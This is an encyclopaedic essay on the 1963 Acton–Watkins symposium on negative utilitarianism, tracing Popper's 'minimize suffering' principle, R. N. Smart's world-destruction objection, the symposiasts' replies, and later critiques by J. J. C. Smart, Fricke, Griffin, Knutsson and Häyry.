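# Acton and Watkins on Negative Utilitarianism: The 1963 Aristotelian Society Symposium

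## What were Acton and Watkins responding to?

"Negative Utilitarianism" is a pair of papers by the British philosophers H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins on whether people morally ought to reduce suffering or to increase happiness. They wrote the papers for a symposium at the annual joint session of the Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association, held in Newcastle upon Tyne from 12 to 14 July 1963. Acton spoke first and Watkins second. The Aristotelian Society (1963) published the papers in Supplementary Volume 37 with the session's other symposia.

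Acton, a moral and political philosopher known for his criticism of Marxism, edited *Philosophy*, the journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy. Watkins was Reader in Philosophy at the London School of Economics, in Karl Popper's department. He was such a close ally of Popper that The Independent's *Obituary* compared him to T. H. Huxley, "Darwin's bulldog".

The question came from Popper, who suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that people should aim for the least suffering instead of the most happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) replied in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a note in *Mind*, that anyone who took this seriously would have to kill the whole human race if they could do it painlessly. His brother J. J. C. Smart (1989), in a paper also called *Negative utilitarianism*, reports that Acton and Watkins both rejected the doctrine R. N. Smart had drawn from Popper. Each also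 answered the objection, and both still gave suffering some priority.

### Popper's two notes

Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, where the two weigh equally. On this view, an hour of toothache and an hour of equally intense pleasure cancel out, even if different people feel them.

Popper argued that this was a mistake in two endnotes to a book about Plato and the roots of totalitarian politics. In note 6 to chapter 5, he lists what he takes to be the main principles of a humanitarian ethics. One of them is that all moral urgency rests on the urgency of suffering. He therefore wants to replace "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all", or "Minimize suffering" for short. Most of his reasons are in note 2 to chapter 9, a chapter in which he defends piecemeal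 reform against Utopian planning. They differ a good deal in strength, so it is best to consider them separately.

Popper's mildest claim is that promoting happiness is "much less urgent" than helping those who suffer. He argues that someone in pain makes a direct appeal for help, while a man who is already doing well makes no such appeal to be made happier. On this view, promoting happiness is still somewhat urgent.

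Popper goes much further on weighing pleasure against pain. He objects that the utilitarian formula assumes one continuous scale on which pain is just negative pleasure, whereas from the moral point of view pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure at all, "and especially not one man's pain by another man's pleasure". The word "especially" runs two claims together. One is that my enjoyment can't outweigh your agony, a common complaint against utilitarianism that plenty of people who reject everything else in Popper's notes would accept. The other, that my own enjoyment can never outweigh my own discomfort, is much harder to believe. In *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, a German survey of the versions of negative utilitarianism, Fricke (2002) points to people who get tattoos, or who work overtime to afford luxuries. They put up with a period they would rather not live through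 for the sake of later pleasure, and they don't seem to be making a mistake.

Popper's remaining reason is that ethics becomes clearer if we state our demands negatively. He compares this with his philosophy of science, in which the task is to eliminate false theories, not to establish true ones. He adds that preventing suffering has little to do with "matters of taste", while promoting happiness has a lot to do with them. This is a point about how to frame a demand so that people can agree on it, so one could accept it and still think that happiness and suffering matter equally.

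Popper's remarks are hard to combine into a single theory. Enough happiness might sometimes justify a little suffering if happiness is merely less urgent, but not if pleasure can never outweigh pain. Popper also wants people to share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger in a famine, as equally as possible, and no rule about totals can ensure that. Fricke seems right to conclude that the proposal suggests a family of related theories but doesn't supply a complete one. Popper says that rational argument cannot completely settle the matter.

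Popper offered the principle alongside two others in the same note. One is tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and does not propagate intolerance. The other is the fight against tyranny, which he explains as the attempt to protect the other principles through laws and institutions rather than relying on the benevolence of those in power. He describes "Minimize suffering" as one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". He objects to "Maximize happiness" partly because it is apt to produce a benevolent dictatorship. He was thinking about what a government may do to people in the name of their good, and he had decided to write the book on the day in March 1938 he heard that Germany had invaded Austria.

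### R. N. Smart's two pages

R. N. Smart's paper takes up barely two pages of *Mind*, and it gave negative utilitarianism its name. The doctrine he attacks is what later writers call strong negative utilitarianism: the right act is the one that leaves the least total suffering, and nothing else counts. His main argument, the world-destruction objection, goes like this:

1. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly.
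2. If the ruler leaves it alone, the people now alive are certain to suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
3. So using the weapon is bound to reduce suffering.
4. If minimising suffering is what duty consists in, the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. But using it would be wicked, so there is something wrong with the principle.

The argument is so hard to get around because its second premise requires very little to be true. One future headache somewhere would be enough, so R. N. Smart doesn't have to say that most lives are miserable or predict anything about future generations. He admits that his example is fanciful, "though unfortunately much less so" than it would once have seemed; he was writing thirteen years after Hiroshima.

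He notes that a classical utilitarian can explain why the act is wicked by pointing to all the happiness in the lives it would destroy. In a footnote he considers another explanation, that conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of it. But he finds the metaphysics of that feeling odd and does not pursue the idea.

R. N. Smart then scales the case down to single killings. If only suffering counts, a painless death benefits the victim. One could object that the victim's family will grieve and may lose a breadwinner, and that a society with no rule against murder would become chaotic and therefore miserable. Smart answers that grief out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational, since the dead person has escaped so much suffering. The state could deal with the other two problems by licensing killings. It could permit the painless killing of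 unwanted children, much as people dispose of kittens, as long as this didn't upset the balance of the population. Abortion by a harmless method would be right too. Killing needn't even be painless, because over the years bad teeth and disease will cause most people much more pain than "the brief misery of the stiletto".

The paper's answer about grief is its weakest argument. Irrational grief hurts as much as rational grief, so a theory that counts only suffering has to count it. A negative utilitarian could reasonably say that real murders usually increase total suffering, because they leave other people frightened and bereaved. This reply fails if everyone dies at once, because nobody is left to mourn or be afraid. The death of everyone is therefore a better objection than the smaller cases, even though it is much less realistic.

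R. N. Smart concedes to Popper that people agree more readily about evils than about goods, which gives the negative formula advantages as a "conservative political principle". But he thinks the absurd and wicked judgements it leads to outweigh these advantages, particularly as classical utilitarianism already supports many of the same judgements about suffering. Torture is likely to make a person less happy, so a rule to maximise happiness will generally condemn it too.

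He also concedes that the example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, because of Popper's other two principles. The benevolent world-exploder, as he calls the imagined ruler, is presumably intolerant or a tyrant or both. He gives two answers. First, the other principles have a straightforward justification, so they are not basic in the way that minimising suffering is. We oppose even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but the explosion would leave no one to suffer. Second, even if these principles are basic, they now conflict with the duty to minimise suffering, and someone who takes that duty seriously should surely let it win.

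Popper's text gives the first answer some support, since he describes the fight against tyranny as a safeguard for other principles. But tolerance is among the things it safeguards, and Popper never derives tolerance from the reduction of suffering. The second answer is little more than an assertion. Popper did not rank his principles, and a person can take one of three principles seriously without always letting it override the other two. Popper is still open to criticism, though, because if all moral urgency comes from suffering, as he wrote, it is not obvious why tolerance would carry enough weight to forbid the world-exploder from acting.

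J. J. C. Smart, a classical utilitarian with no stake in defending Popper, thought charity should keep us from reading Popper as a negative utilitarian in the sense that Smart's brother, R. N. Smart, described. That is probably fair to Popper, but the objection still applies to anyone else who might want to hold that doctrine.

### Which view does the objection hit?

Weak negative utilitarianism is the view that happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts for more. The simplest version multiplies all suffering by a fixed number greater than one before subtracting it from happiness. Fricke shows how the views differ using an example with two people and three possible worlds.

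| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: happiness / suffering | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 6 |
| Second person: happiness / suffering | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 1 |
| Happiness minus suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A classical utilitarian picks World 3, while a strong negative utilitarian picks World 1, which is the worst of the three by the classical count. A weak negative utilitarian's choice depends on the multiplier. If suffering counts double, the scores are −7, −7 and −6, and World 3 is still the best. If it counts triple, Worlds 1 and 3 tie, and with any higher multiplier World 1 is the best.

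The same arithmetic applies to the ruler's weapon. *H* is all the happiness still to come if people live on, and *S* is all the suffering. Killing everyone painlessly reduces both to zero.

- Under strong negative utilitarianism the ruler should do it whenever *S* is greater than zero, which is to say always.
- Under classical utilitarianism the ruler should do it only if *S* is greater than *H*.
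- Under weak negative utilitarianism with multiplier *k*, the ruler should do it only if *k* × *S* is greater than *H*.

As R. N. Smart states it, the objection applies to the strong view. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, also has the strong view in mind when he calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism. A moderate weak view avoids the objection as long as the future holds enough happiness. If the future holds three times as much happiness as suffering, a view that multiplies suffering by less than three will not imply that the world should be destroyed. But this makes humanity's survival depend on a guess about the future and on a number nobody knows how to set, which some people will find nearly as disturbing as the original conclusion.

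A moral theory can count happiness as a good and still imply that humanity should be destroyed. In 1955, three years before R. N. Smart's paper, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised an argument very similar to Smart's against his own view. Petersson sets out the reasoning in *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (2009). Hedenius judged acts by their consequences, and he counted friendship and beauty as goods along with pleasure. But he also believed that some evils, such as a child being tormented to death, are so terrible that no quantity of good can outweigh them. Such things happen, so on this view human life as a whole is bad. We have a duty to abolish a bad thing if we can do so without making matters worse elsewhere, and he saw nothing of value in the universe apart from human beings and their experiences. It follows that anyone who could kill all of humanity ought to do it, as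 long as the killing is quick enough not to cause more suffering than it prevents.

In effect, Hedenius had given infinite weight to the worst evils, while ordinary pleasures could still offset ordinary pains. His view is very different from the claim that only suffering counts, but it leads to the same conclusion.

Hedenius could hardly imagine anything more absurd than a duty to blow up himself, his family and everyone else. As Petersson explains, he kept his pessimism but gave up the rule that good and evil count the same whenever they occur. If past horrors count for less, then each generation's verdict on life is relative to its own time, and ours has no right to make its verdict final for later generations. This defence is weak, because discounting the Thirty Years' War doesn't make the suffering of children today count for less, and a theory about the best consequences doesn't obviously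 require respect for the opinions of later generations. In 1982 Hedenius still called the murder of mankind an absurd idea, but granted that it followed from the pessimism he believed to be correct.

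## How did they answer the world-destruction objection?

Acton answered R. N. Smart by denying that Popper's principle requires the ruler to use the weapon, while Watkins denied that using it would minimise suffering, because life might evolve again afterwards. J. J. C. Smart replied to both of them in 1989, in a collection of essays in Watkins's honour. He had already agreed with his brother in 1973 that anyone whose only ultimate principle was to minimise misery should approve of the benevolent world-exploder.

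### Acton: reducing suffering is not eliminating it

Acton says that eliminating suffering is not the same as "reducing it" or as reaching Popper's "least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thinks only Popper's formula is at all plausible as a substitute for ordinary utilitarianism. He then asks whether the ruler who destroys humanity wouldn't be making "a terrible mistake" by overlooking the difference.

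The distinction between reducing and eliminating fits ordinary speech. If a town council promises to reduce traffic, nobody expects it to close every road. But J. J. C. Smart answers that "surely eliminating is a case of reducing", and that for a negative utilitarian it is the best case. He compares Acton to someone who says that zero is not a number.

Suppose the ruler has three options. If he does nothing, people will suffer 100 units in total. If he spends the treasury on hospitals and famine relief, they will suffer 40. If he uses the weapon, they will suffer 0. Since 0 is the least, J. J. C. Smart is right that strong negative utilitarianism implies he should use the weapon. Popper's wording doesn't help Acton much. "The least amount" means 0, not 40, and "avoidable" doesn't exclude any of the suffering, because a ruler who has the weapon can avoid all 100 units.

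Acton could give a better reply by relying on the word "reduce" alone. A ruler who brings suffering down to 40 has reduced it, so he has done his duty without using the weapon. But he is still allowed to use it, since bringing suffering down to 0 also reduces it, and a moral principle is poorly defended by saying that it permits killing everyone but doesn't require it. The weaker duty is also too easy to fulfil in ordinary cases, since a ruler could reduce suffering from 100 to 99 and then stop.

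A worse problem is that the ruler could reach 40 either by building hospitals or, if everyone could expect to suffer equally, by painlessly killing three people in every five. Both methods reduce suffering without eliminating it, so Acton's distinction does not rule out the second. It rules out the killing only when the ruler goes on to kill everyone who is left.

It is also not clear that R. N. Smart confused the two ideas. In *Negative Utilitarianism* he says the weapon is "bound to diminish suffering", which is a claim about reducing it. The word "elimination" comes from a sentence by Popper that R. N. Smart quotes in his opening paragraph. Popper used both kinds of wording, and Acton chose the one easier to defend. This reading is charitable to Popper, but it doesn't show that R. N. Smart misread him.

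### Could "for all" mean that people must go on living?

A better defence might start from the words "for all" in Popper's formula, "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". This is a reconstruction of what Acton could have argued, since the sentence in which he draws his distinction doesn't rest on those words. The formula may be an instruction about how people's lives should go, and may take for granted that there will be people. If a hospital director asks for the least possible pain for all the patients on a ward, a doctor who kills them in their sleep has not done what the director asked.

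Popper's text gives this reading some support. He introduces the formula as something to demand "more modestly" than the greatest happiness, and abolishing mankind is not a modest aim. He also wants people to share unavoidable suffering equally, which they can do only if they are alive.

The three possible instructions to the ruler lead to different verdicts:

| Instruction | 100 units | 40 units, by relief work | 0 units, nobody left |
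|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the least suffering | Wrong | Wrong | Required |
| Reduce suffering | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leave the least suffering, provided that people go on living | Wrong | Required | Wrong |

Only the third instruction gives the answer Acton wanted. It rules out the empty world because nobody is in it, whatever the amount of suffering, so J. J. C. Smart's remark about zero doesn't affect it. But the instruction needs to specify who has to go on living. If one survivor is enough, the ruler should kill everyone else. With ten people who would each suffer 10 units, that reduces the total from 100 to 10, which is far better than the hospitals could do.

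Switching from total to average suffering doesn't solve this. The ruler could no longer use the score to defend the explosion, because an empty world has no average (zero divided by zero is undefined). But suppose that one of the ten people will suffer 55 units and the others 5 each. The average is 10, and killing the person who suffers most would halve it. The principle would therefore recommend the killing, even though it began as concern for people in pain.

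The instruction therefore has to protect everyone now alive. That blocks the killings but creates serious problems for a negative utilitarian. It would forbid a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who is in agony and begs for it, unless we add an exception for people who want to die. It also gives weight to people's lives or wishes, regardless of the amount of suffering, which strong negative utilitarianism rules out. Acton could accept this because he rejected the strong view anyway, but someone who hoped to rescue that view with his distinction could not.

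Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, explicitly adds the missing element. He defines negative utilitarianism as a theory that requires us "either to minimize or to reduce ill-being", but his answer to the objection doesn't depend on the difference between the two verbs. He says that people have two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to rule themselves, and that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first. Someone with a "Big Red Button" that would make humankind disappear would have no duty to press it, because humankind can choose to continue despite the suffering. Dissenters may end their own lives but not other people's. When one person's needs conflict with another's, Häyry leaves the case to further ethical analysis rather than adding up the frustrated needs to find the smallest total.

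This answer is more convincing than Acton's, but it treats humankind as a single agent that accepts its own suffering, and children who are not yet born have accepted nothing. Häyry makes a similar point when he argues that would-be parents have a strong, though not final, duty not to have children. Someone about to press the button could claim to be acting for those children. Häyry can still say that their needs conflict with the wishes of the living, but then his rule for conflicts postpones the verdict, so the firm "no" needs another justification.

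Braus (2026), in *Beyond Beneficence*, tries to give the word "avoidable" a fuller meaning. Writing about the care of dying patients, he argues that we may tolerate suffering if the person consents to it, if nobody can relieve it, or if relieving it would cause something worse. The last two conditions give the ruler no reason to hold back, because his weapon works and is painless, so the answer depends on consent. Most people probably do accept toothache as part of a life they want to keep, but a child who is being tortured does not accept the torture. Braus also counts violations of consent as suffering, so killing people against their will adds to the total. But people will go on violating one another's consent for as long as they exist, so a ruler who only counts violations might still decide that one final violation was the smaller evil.

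### Watkins: life could start again

Watkins objects to the factual part of the argument. Even if the ruler destroyed all life, he says, living matter "might emerge from the slime once more". Evolution would then start again, and it might bring even more pain than the human race would have suffered had it survived. To be sure of preventing this, the pain minimiser would have to destroy "the very possibility of life", which Watkins likes to think is in principle beyond human power.

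Watkins is generous to R. N. Smart in answering the stronger version of his example, in which everything dies. The weapon in the original example kills only the human race, yet R. N. Smart ends by calling the world-exploder the saviour of mankind "and for that matter of the animals too". The weapon could save the animals from suffering only by killing them as well. If only humans died, animals would go on suffering, and new life would not have to emerge for suffering to continue. Knutsson points out that there might even be more wild animals in a world without humans, and no humans left who could help them.

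Watkins refutes R. N. Smart's claim that destroying life is "bound" to diminish suffering, since life could return in a more painful form. But it doesn't follow that a pain minimiser needs to destroy the very possibility of life. A surgeon can have good reason to remove a tumour without abolishing the possibility of cancer, if the operation is likely enough to leave the patient better off.

J. J. C. Smart makes much the same point in his reply. Some experts believe that the higher forms of life on Earth depended on many lucky accidents, in which case beings that can suffer would probably not evolve again. If these experts are wrong, the world-exploder should kill the bacteria, plants and insects too. He adds that an explosion of the whole world would surely do this. If even that is impossible, the exploder might still secure "a pain free globe for hundreds of millions of years". There may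 also be suffering on the planets of distant stars, but a negative utilitarian has a duty only to minimise suffering as far as he or she can.

It helps to write the disagreement as a comparison of expected suffering, in which we multiply each possible amount by its probability. Let *S* be the suffering if life continues, *p* the chance that life re-evolves after the explosion, and *S′* the suffering it would then contain. The explosion itself is painless. Destruction therefore minimises expected suffering if

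*p* × *S′* < *S*.

Suppose that *S* is 100 and *S′* is 300, so Watkins is right that the second round would be much worse. If *p* is 0.1, the expected suffering after the explosion is 30, and the ruler should destroy the world. If *p* is 0.5, it is 150, and the ruler should leave the weapon alone. The two options are equal when *p* is one third. If the second round would be no worse than the first, Watkins's reply fails for any *p* below 1.

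So Watkins needs new life to be both fairly likely and considerably more painful, but he says only that it "might" emerge and would "perhaps" involve more pain. That shows the ruler can't be certain, but it doesn't show that the ruler should hold back.

J. J. C. Smart's points fit into the same comparison. Lucky accidents and dead bacteria both make *p* smaller. Suffering on distant planets makes no difference, because it is there whatever the ruler does. With 1,000 extra units on each side, he is comparing 1,030 with 1,100 instead of 30 with 100. The long painless interval is a weaker point, because postponing 300 units of suffering does not reduce them. The interval helps if it leaves less time for suffering before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Knutsson makes a similar point when he says that a new civilisation might not have time to evolve and spread into space.

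The value of *S* is just as uncertain. It covers all the suffering that would occur if the ruler did nothing, including that of animals and of whatever lives on Earth after humans die out naturally. Knutsson notes that if humanity survives, it might learn to reduce the suffering of wild animals or of beings elsewhere in the universe, but it might also colonise space and multiply suffering there. If the possibility of colonisation raised *S* from 100 to 200, a 0.5 chance of new life would no longer support Watkins, because 150 is less than 200 and destruction would be the better option.

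His argument would have been better if he had considered that the weapon might fail. Knutsson doubts that a nuclear war would kill everyone, and thinks that killing everyone with pathogens would be extremely difficult. In the case where new life has only a 0.1 chance of evolving, adding a one-in-five chance that the weapon leaves survivors who will suffer 500 units between them brings the expected suffering to 124, with 24 from the weapon working and 100 from it failing. That is worse than doing nothing, so a negative utilitarian with a real bomb has a good reason not to use it. But R. N. Smart stipulated that the weapon in his example works.

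### Is the act still wicked?

Suppose that the ruler's scientists put the chance of new life at one half, so he doesn't use the weapon. A year later they learn that complex life was less likely to arise than they had thought, and they lower their estimate to one in ten. By this reasoning, he now has a duty to kill everyone, though his subjects are the same people, with the same plans and the same wish to go on living, and only the scientists' estimate has changed. Even in the first year, his reason for sparing them was the pain of creatures that might exist hundreds of millions of years later, and that doesn't seem to be why it would be wicked to kill them.

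If the example is persuasive partly because such weapons exist, Watkins can reasonably ask what would actually happen after someone used them. He gives negative utilitarians grounds for caution, which matters a good deal in practice. But the objection also works as a purely fictional case, because it is about what the ruler ought to do if destruction would minimise suffering. R. N. Smart can therefore stipulate that life will never return.

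Watkins might reply that no human being could be in that position, so a principle for human conduct needn't cover it. This is a respectable view about ethics, but it doesn't answer the objection. The ruler in the example above had to use the weapon when the chance of new life was one in ten, so he didn't need the power to make life impossible.

R. N. Smart's smaller cases are even harder for both replies to answer. In one, someone could painlessly kill a hermit with no family or friends, without anyone finding out. The hermit's death would reduce the world's suffering without eliminating it, so Acton's distinction gives no reason to spare him. It would also have no effect on whether life evolves again. Strong negative utilitarianism still implies that killing him is right if he would otherwise have had a single toothache.

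A negative utilitarian could answer that people do less harm if they never make such calculations, so we should bring everyone up to refuse to kill. Knutsson, who defends negative utilitarianism, doesn't think this works. Teaching people to refuse doesn't change which act is right according to the theory, so killing everyone could still be right. It might even be best for a few people, such as presidents or dictators, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances.

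Watkins's wording suggests that he saw more value in life than the theory allows. He *likes* to think that nobody could destroy the very possibility of life. That thought is comforting only if life is worth having for some reason other than reducing suffering. Someone who cared only about suffering would find it terrible, because it would mean that nobody could ever guarantee an end to pain.

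## What did they put in its place, and what did later philosophers make of it?

J. J. C. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* reports that Acton and Watkins both "consider and reject" the doctrine that his brother, R. N. Smart, had extracted from Popper. Yet Watkins describes himself in the symposium as "a sort of negative utilitarian", and WordDisk's online encyclopaedia entry *H. B. Acton* reports that Acton "endorsed a version of negative utilitarianism". These statements can all be true if they refer to different versions of the doctrine. R. N. Smart attacked the strong version, on which only suffering counts. Someone can reject that and still believe that suffering matters more than happiness, or that relieving it should come first.

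Other philosophers have since combined the two attitudes. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist endorsed the world-destruction objection in 1995 but also called themselves "members of the negative utilitarian family", because they thought unhappiness has greater weight than happiness. Knutsson (2016) quotes them and Watkins in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had written that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* repeats Knutsson's list. Ord was criticising weak versions as well as strong ones, so Watkins is a fair counterexample, but he is not evidence that the strong version has had academic defenders.

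### What Watkins was against

Watkins explains his label briefly. He says he is "anti-evil rather than pro-good" and regards all suffering as bad, and he adds in brackets that he also thinks some things are bad that need not involve suffering.

Watkins thinks all suffering is bad, which puts him at odds with people who welcome the suffering of the guilty. But a classical utilitarian would agree with him, so this belief alone doesn't make someone a negative utilitarian. Watkins differs from classical utilitarians in being against evil *rather than* for good.

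The remark in brackets takes him outside strong negative utilitarianism. Suppose that a man's wife and friends despise him but hide it so well that he dies content, and that the pretence costs them nothing. Nobody has suffered, so a strong negative utilitarian can find nothing bad in the man's life. Watkins could say that the deception was bad anyway. (The example isn't his, and his remark doesn't list the things he had in mind.)

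If painless killing is one of those things, Watkins has a much more direct answer to R. N. Smart than his point about life re-emerging from the slime. He can say that the ruler would do something terrible to each of his subjects, whether or not they felt it. But if Watkins still wants to minimize total evil, he faces the same difficulty as Braus did with consent, because one last enormous crime might prevent all the later ones. A longer list of evils can even strengthen the case for an empty world, which contains none of them.

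To avoid this, Watkins needs either some good that makes survival worth its evils, or a rule against committing certain evils even to prevent more of them. Being "anti-evil rather than pro-good" provides neither. Häyry, who counts frustrated autonomy as an evil alongside suffering, saw that adding to the list of evils wasn't enough. He describes his procedure for conflicts as a "side constraint" of the kind found in rule-based ethics, and accepts that it takes him beyond the usual scope of utilitarianism. Watkins may have been making a similar concession when he wrote "a sort of".

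### Three ways of putting suffering first

Fricke distinguishes three things that people might mean when they say that suffering has priority: a practical rule, a greater weight, or an absolute priority. To see how these differ, suppose a woman has one free afternoon and can either drive a neighbour with toothache to the dentist or take her nieces to the fair. The nieces don't know about the fair, so they won't be disappointed to miss it. The trip to the dentist would prevent 10 units of suffering, and the fair would produce 15 units of happiness.

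If the priority is only a practical rule, she should normally help the neighbour, because it is usually easier to do good by removing suffering than by creating happiness. But the rule is a shortcut to the greatest total, so in the unusual case where she knows the figures, she should go to the fair. Fricke points out that this kind of priority belongs within classical utilitarianism and isn't a rival theory.

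If suffering has greater weight, say double, the toothache counts for 20 against the treat's 15, and she should go to the dentist. A treat worth 25 would still outweigh the toothache. If suffering has absolute priority, no treat could outweigh it, however many nieces enjoyed it.

People who accept absolute priority can still disagree about what she should do once the toothache is cured and no other suffering needs her attention. In the three versions Fricke describes, taking the nieces to the fair is then a duty, is admirable but optional, or has no moral significance.

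Fricke thinks that giving suffering greater weight is the hardest of the three views to justify, even though it looks like a sensible compromise. To compare 15 units of happiness with 10 units of suffering, we need a common scale, and he doubts that we could construct one without asking which combinations people would accept. Suppose the neighbour would gladly put up with an afternoon of toothache for a week by the sea. On a scale built from his own preferences, the week outweighs the toothache. If we double the toothache's weight, we may have to tell him that he needs two weeks, and it's hard to see what he could have got wrong. Fricke finds it easier to understand the claim that people are completely mistaken in thinking pleasure can make up for pain, which would be a deep error about life. It would be very strange for them to be wrong by a constant factor of two.

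This is a good objection to putting extra weight on suffering within one person's life, but I think it is much weaker when the suffering and the happiness belong to different people. The neighbour's willingness to trade his toothache for his own holiday doesn't show whether the woman may leave him in pain for the sake of someone else's afternoon out. We might give suffering extra weight because of what we owe to other people, not because we think they underestimate how bad their pain is.

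Watkins seems to want more than a practical rule, since someone who follows such a rule favours good as much as any other classical utilitarian. It is unclear from his remark whether he would give evil greater weight than good or absolute priority over it.

Acton's position is harder to determine. He thought Popper's formula was the only plausible substitute for ordinary utilitarianism, but that doesn't mean he accepted it. WordDisk goes further and describes his version as one on which reducing suffering has "unique moral importance". This probably means that suffering has some special claim on us, since J. J. C. Smart says Acton rejected the doctrine that nothing else matters. That special claim could be either greater weight or absolute priority. A machine-written abstract of Acton and Watkins's symposium also mentions the urgency of aid and a distinction between inflicting harm and relieving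 it, but it doesn't attribute the distinction to either man, and an automatic summary is poor evidence of what Acton believed.

### J. J. C. Smart's rule of thumb

J. J. C. Smart defended the practical rule in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Bernard Williams. He rejected minimising misery as an ultimate principle, but thought that worrying about misery before happiness had a good deal to recommend it "as a subordinate rule of thumb". He argued that we can usually do most for people by removing their miseries, and that people are more likely to agree about what to avoid than about what to seek. Bentham and Mill might disagree about whether poetry is better than pushpin, a simple game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.

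This accounts for much of what Popper wanted, including his point about matters of taste, but not for his claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain. The fair and the toothache may seem a weak test of that claim, since plenty of people would happily let the nieces have their afternoon. A harder case is a broadcaster who could entertain millions of viewers by tormenting one man. A rule of thumb no longer holds when we know that breaking it would produce more happiness overall, and with a large enough audience it would. Classical utilitarians can reply that such broadcasts would probably make people crueller, but someone who believes in the priority of suffering will say that the broadcast would be wrong even if it made no one crueller.

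Smart also insists that "suffering" must mean misery involving actual pain, rather than mere unhappiness, because otherwise the doctrine becomes unclear. He says we set up universities partly for the happiness of understanding the world, but could equally well describe this as removing the unhappiness of ignorance. This kind of redescription is also a problem for Watkins. Once he counts evils that don't involve suffering, ignorance, loneliness and ugliness could be among them. Almost anything done for the sake of some good would then count as fighting an evil, and there would be little difference between being anti-evil and being pro-good. Watkins would have to explain which absences of good are evils.

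### Is the negative view less demanding?

A. D. M. Walker published another paper called *Negative Utilitarianism* in *Mind* in 1974. Fricke cites him as one of the later philosophers who found the theory attractive because it appears to require less of us. Critics often complain that classical utilitarianism requires us to go on making people happier however well off everyone is. If our duty is only to relieve suffering, we can stop when nobody is suffering.

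Fricke notes that this advantage disappears if promoting happiness becomes a duty once we have dealt with the suffering. It survives if promoting happiness is optional or morally neutral, but even then it won't help anyone for a long time, because a strong negative utilitarian has no more time free from duty than a classical one while there is severe suffering anywhere that we could reduce.

Knutsson relies on much the same fact when he defends negative utilitarianism against a different complaint, that it implies no duty to make people happier even when we could do so without giving anything up. He argues that in real life we always give something up, because we could have used the time to prevent severe suffering. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory very demanding.

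### Griffin and the difference between people

Griffin (1979), in *Is unhappiness morally more important than happiness?*, discusses what he calls the Weak Negative Doctrine, the view that we ought both to relieve people's suffering and to make them happier, but that the second is the "slighter obligation". He believed that Popper had spoken for the majority on this point. The doctrine concerns the strength of our duties and doesn't require us to add anything up. Knutsson observes that a utilitarian can build it into a weak negative utilitarianism, but non-utilitarians can accept it too. It is probably the safest description of what Acton and Watkins had in common, since it doesn't assume that either had a formula.

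Griffin thought it better to settle such cases "by appeal to justice" than to apply the doctrine strictly. He cared about whether the person who suffers is also the person who benefits, and said that when we inflict suffering on someone else, it takes "a good deal more benefit" to justify it.

Fricke tries to turn a similar thought into a theory. On his view, people's happiness can make up for their own suffering but not for anyone else's, and we should minimise the suffering that remains uncompensated. In his example of two people and three worlds, the second person's happiness always exceeds her suffering, so only the first person's balance counts. That balance is −3 in World 1, −2 in World 2 and −4 in World 3. World 2 is therefore the best, whereas World 3 is best under classical utilitarianism and World 1 under strong negative utilitarianism. Fricke's answer seems to me the most attractive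 of the three, because the first person gets the best life available to him and the second is still doing well.

The theory also avoids the duty to kill everyone who will ever have a toothache. But it is much less attractive when some lives are full of torment. A happy person's death removes happiness but creates no uncompensated suffering, so we would have to kill any number of happy people if that were the only way to make one tormented life slightly easier. Fricke concludes that a more acceptable theory should count people's preferences, including their wish to go on living, instead of only their pleasures and pains.

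J. J. C. Smart had raised a difficulty for the idea that it matters who suffers. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, he notes that it is sensible to let a dentist hurt you to escape a toothache. He asks why it would not be just as sensible to hurt Jones to the same degree if nothing else will spare Robinson the toothache. He admits that the question is rhetorical and that a defender of fairness could resist it.

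Smart's example involves no pleasure, so classical and strong negative utilitarians agree that we should hurt Jones, and multiplying all suffering by two or by ten makes no difference. If Griffin is right that inflicting pain on another person needs a special justification, all these theories omit that requirement. Many people who were drawn to Popper's line about one man's pain and another man's pleasure may really have been worried about fairness between the two men, which giving suffering priority over happiness would not address.

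### Can a wicked conclusion refute a moral principle?

R. N. Smart argued that because using the weapon would be wicked, the principle that required it must be faulty. This resembles the pattern of scientific testing that Popper had made famous, in which we reject a theory when we observe something that contradicts its prediction. In his 1989 essay, J. J. C. Smart denied that this pattern applies to ethics.

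According to a machine-written abstract of *Negative Utilitarianism*, he held that moral principles express higher-order attitudes and are not hypotheses that "unsatisfactory implications" can falsify. On this view, a person can remain committed to universal benevolence even when it conflicts with ordinary "folk" morality or leads to distressing results in extreme cases. This fits what he had written in 1973, when he called negative utilitarianism theoretically possible and granted that someone might be attracted enough to accept it despite its consequences, though he doubted that many people would.

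Critics have long objected that classical utilitarianism would allow a sheriff to frame and execute an innocent man to prevent riots. With this defence, a classical utilitarian can reply that his dislike of the result doesn't refute the principle. But a negative utilitarian can say the same about the benevolent world-exploder. J. J. C. Smart can still object that the world-exploder would destroy happiness, which will matter to people who, like him, care about it for its own sake, but he has no argument to offer people who don't.

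Häyry takes nearly the opposite view of method. In *Liberal Utilitarianism and Applied Ethics* (1994), he argues that we can falsify the views behind moral decisions by showing they are inconsistent, and test them further against people's intuitive responses. He developed his later theory this way, adjusting it until he could accept its implications for murder and extinction.

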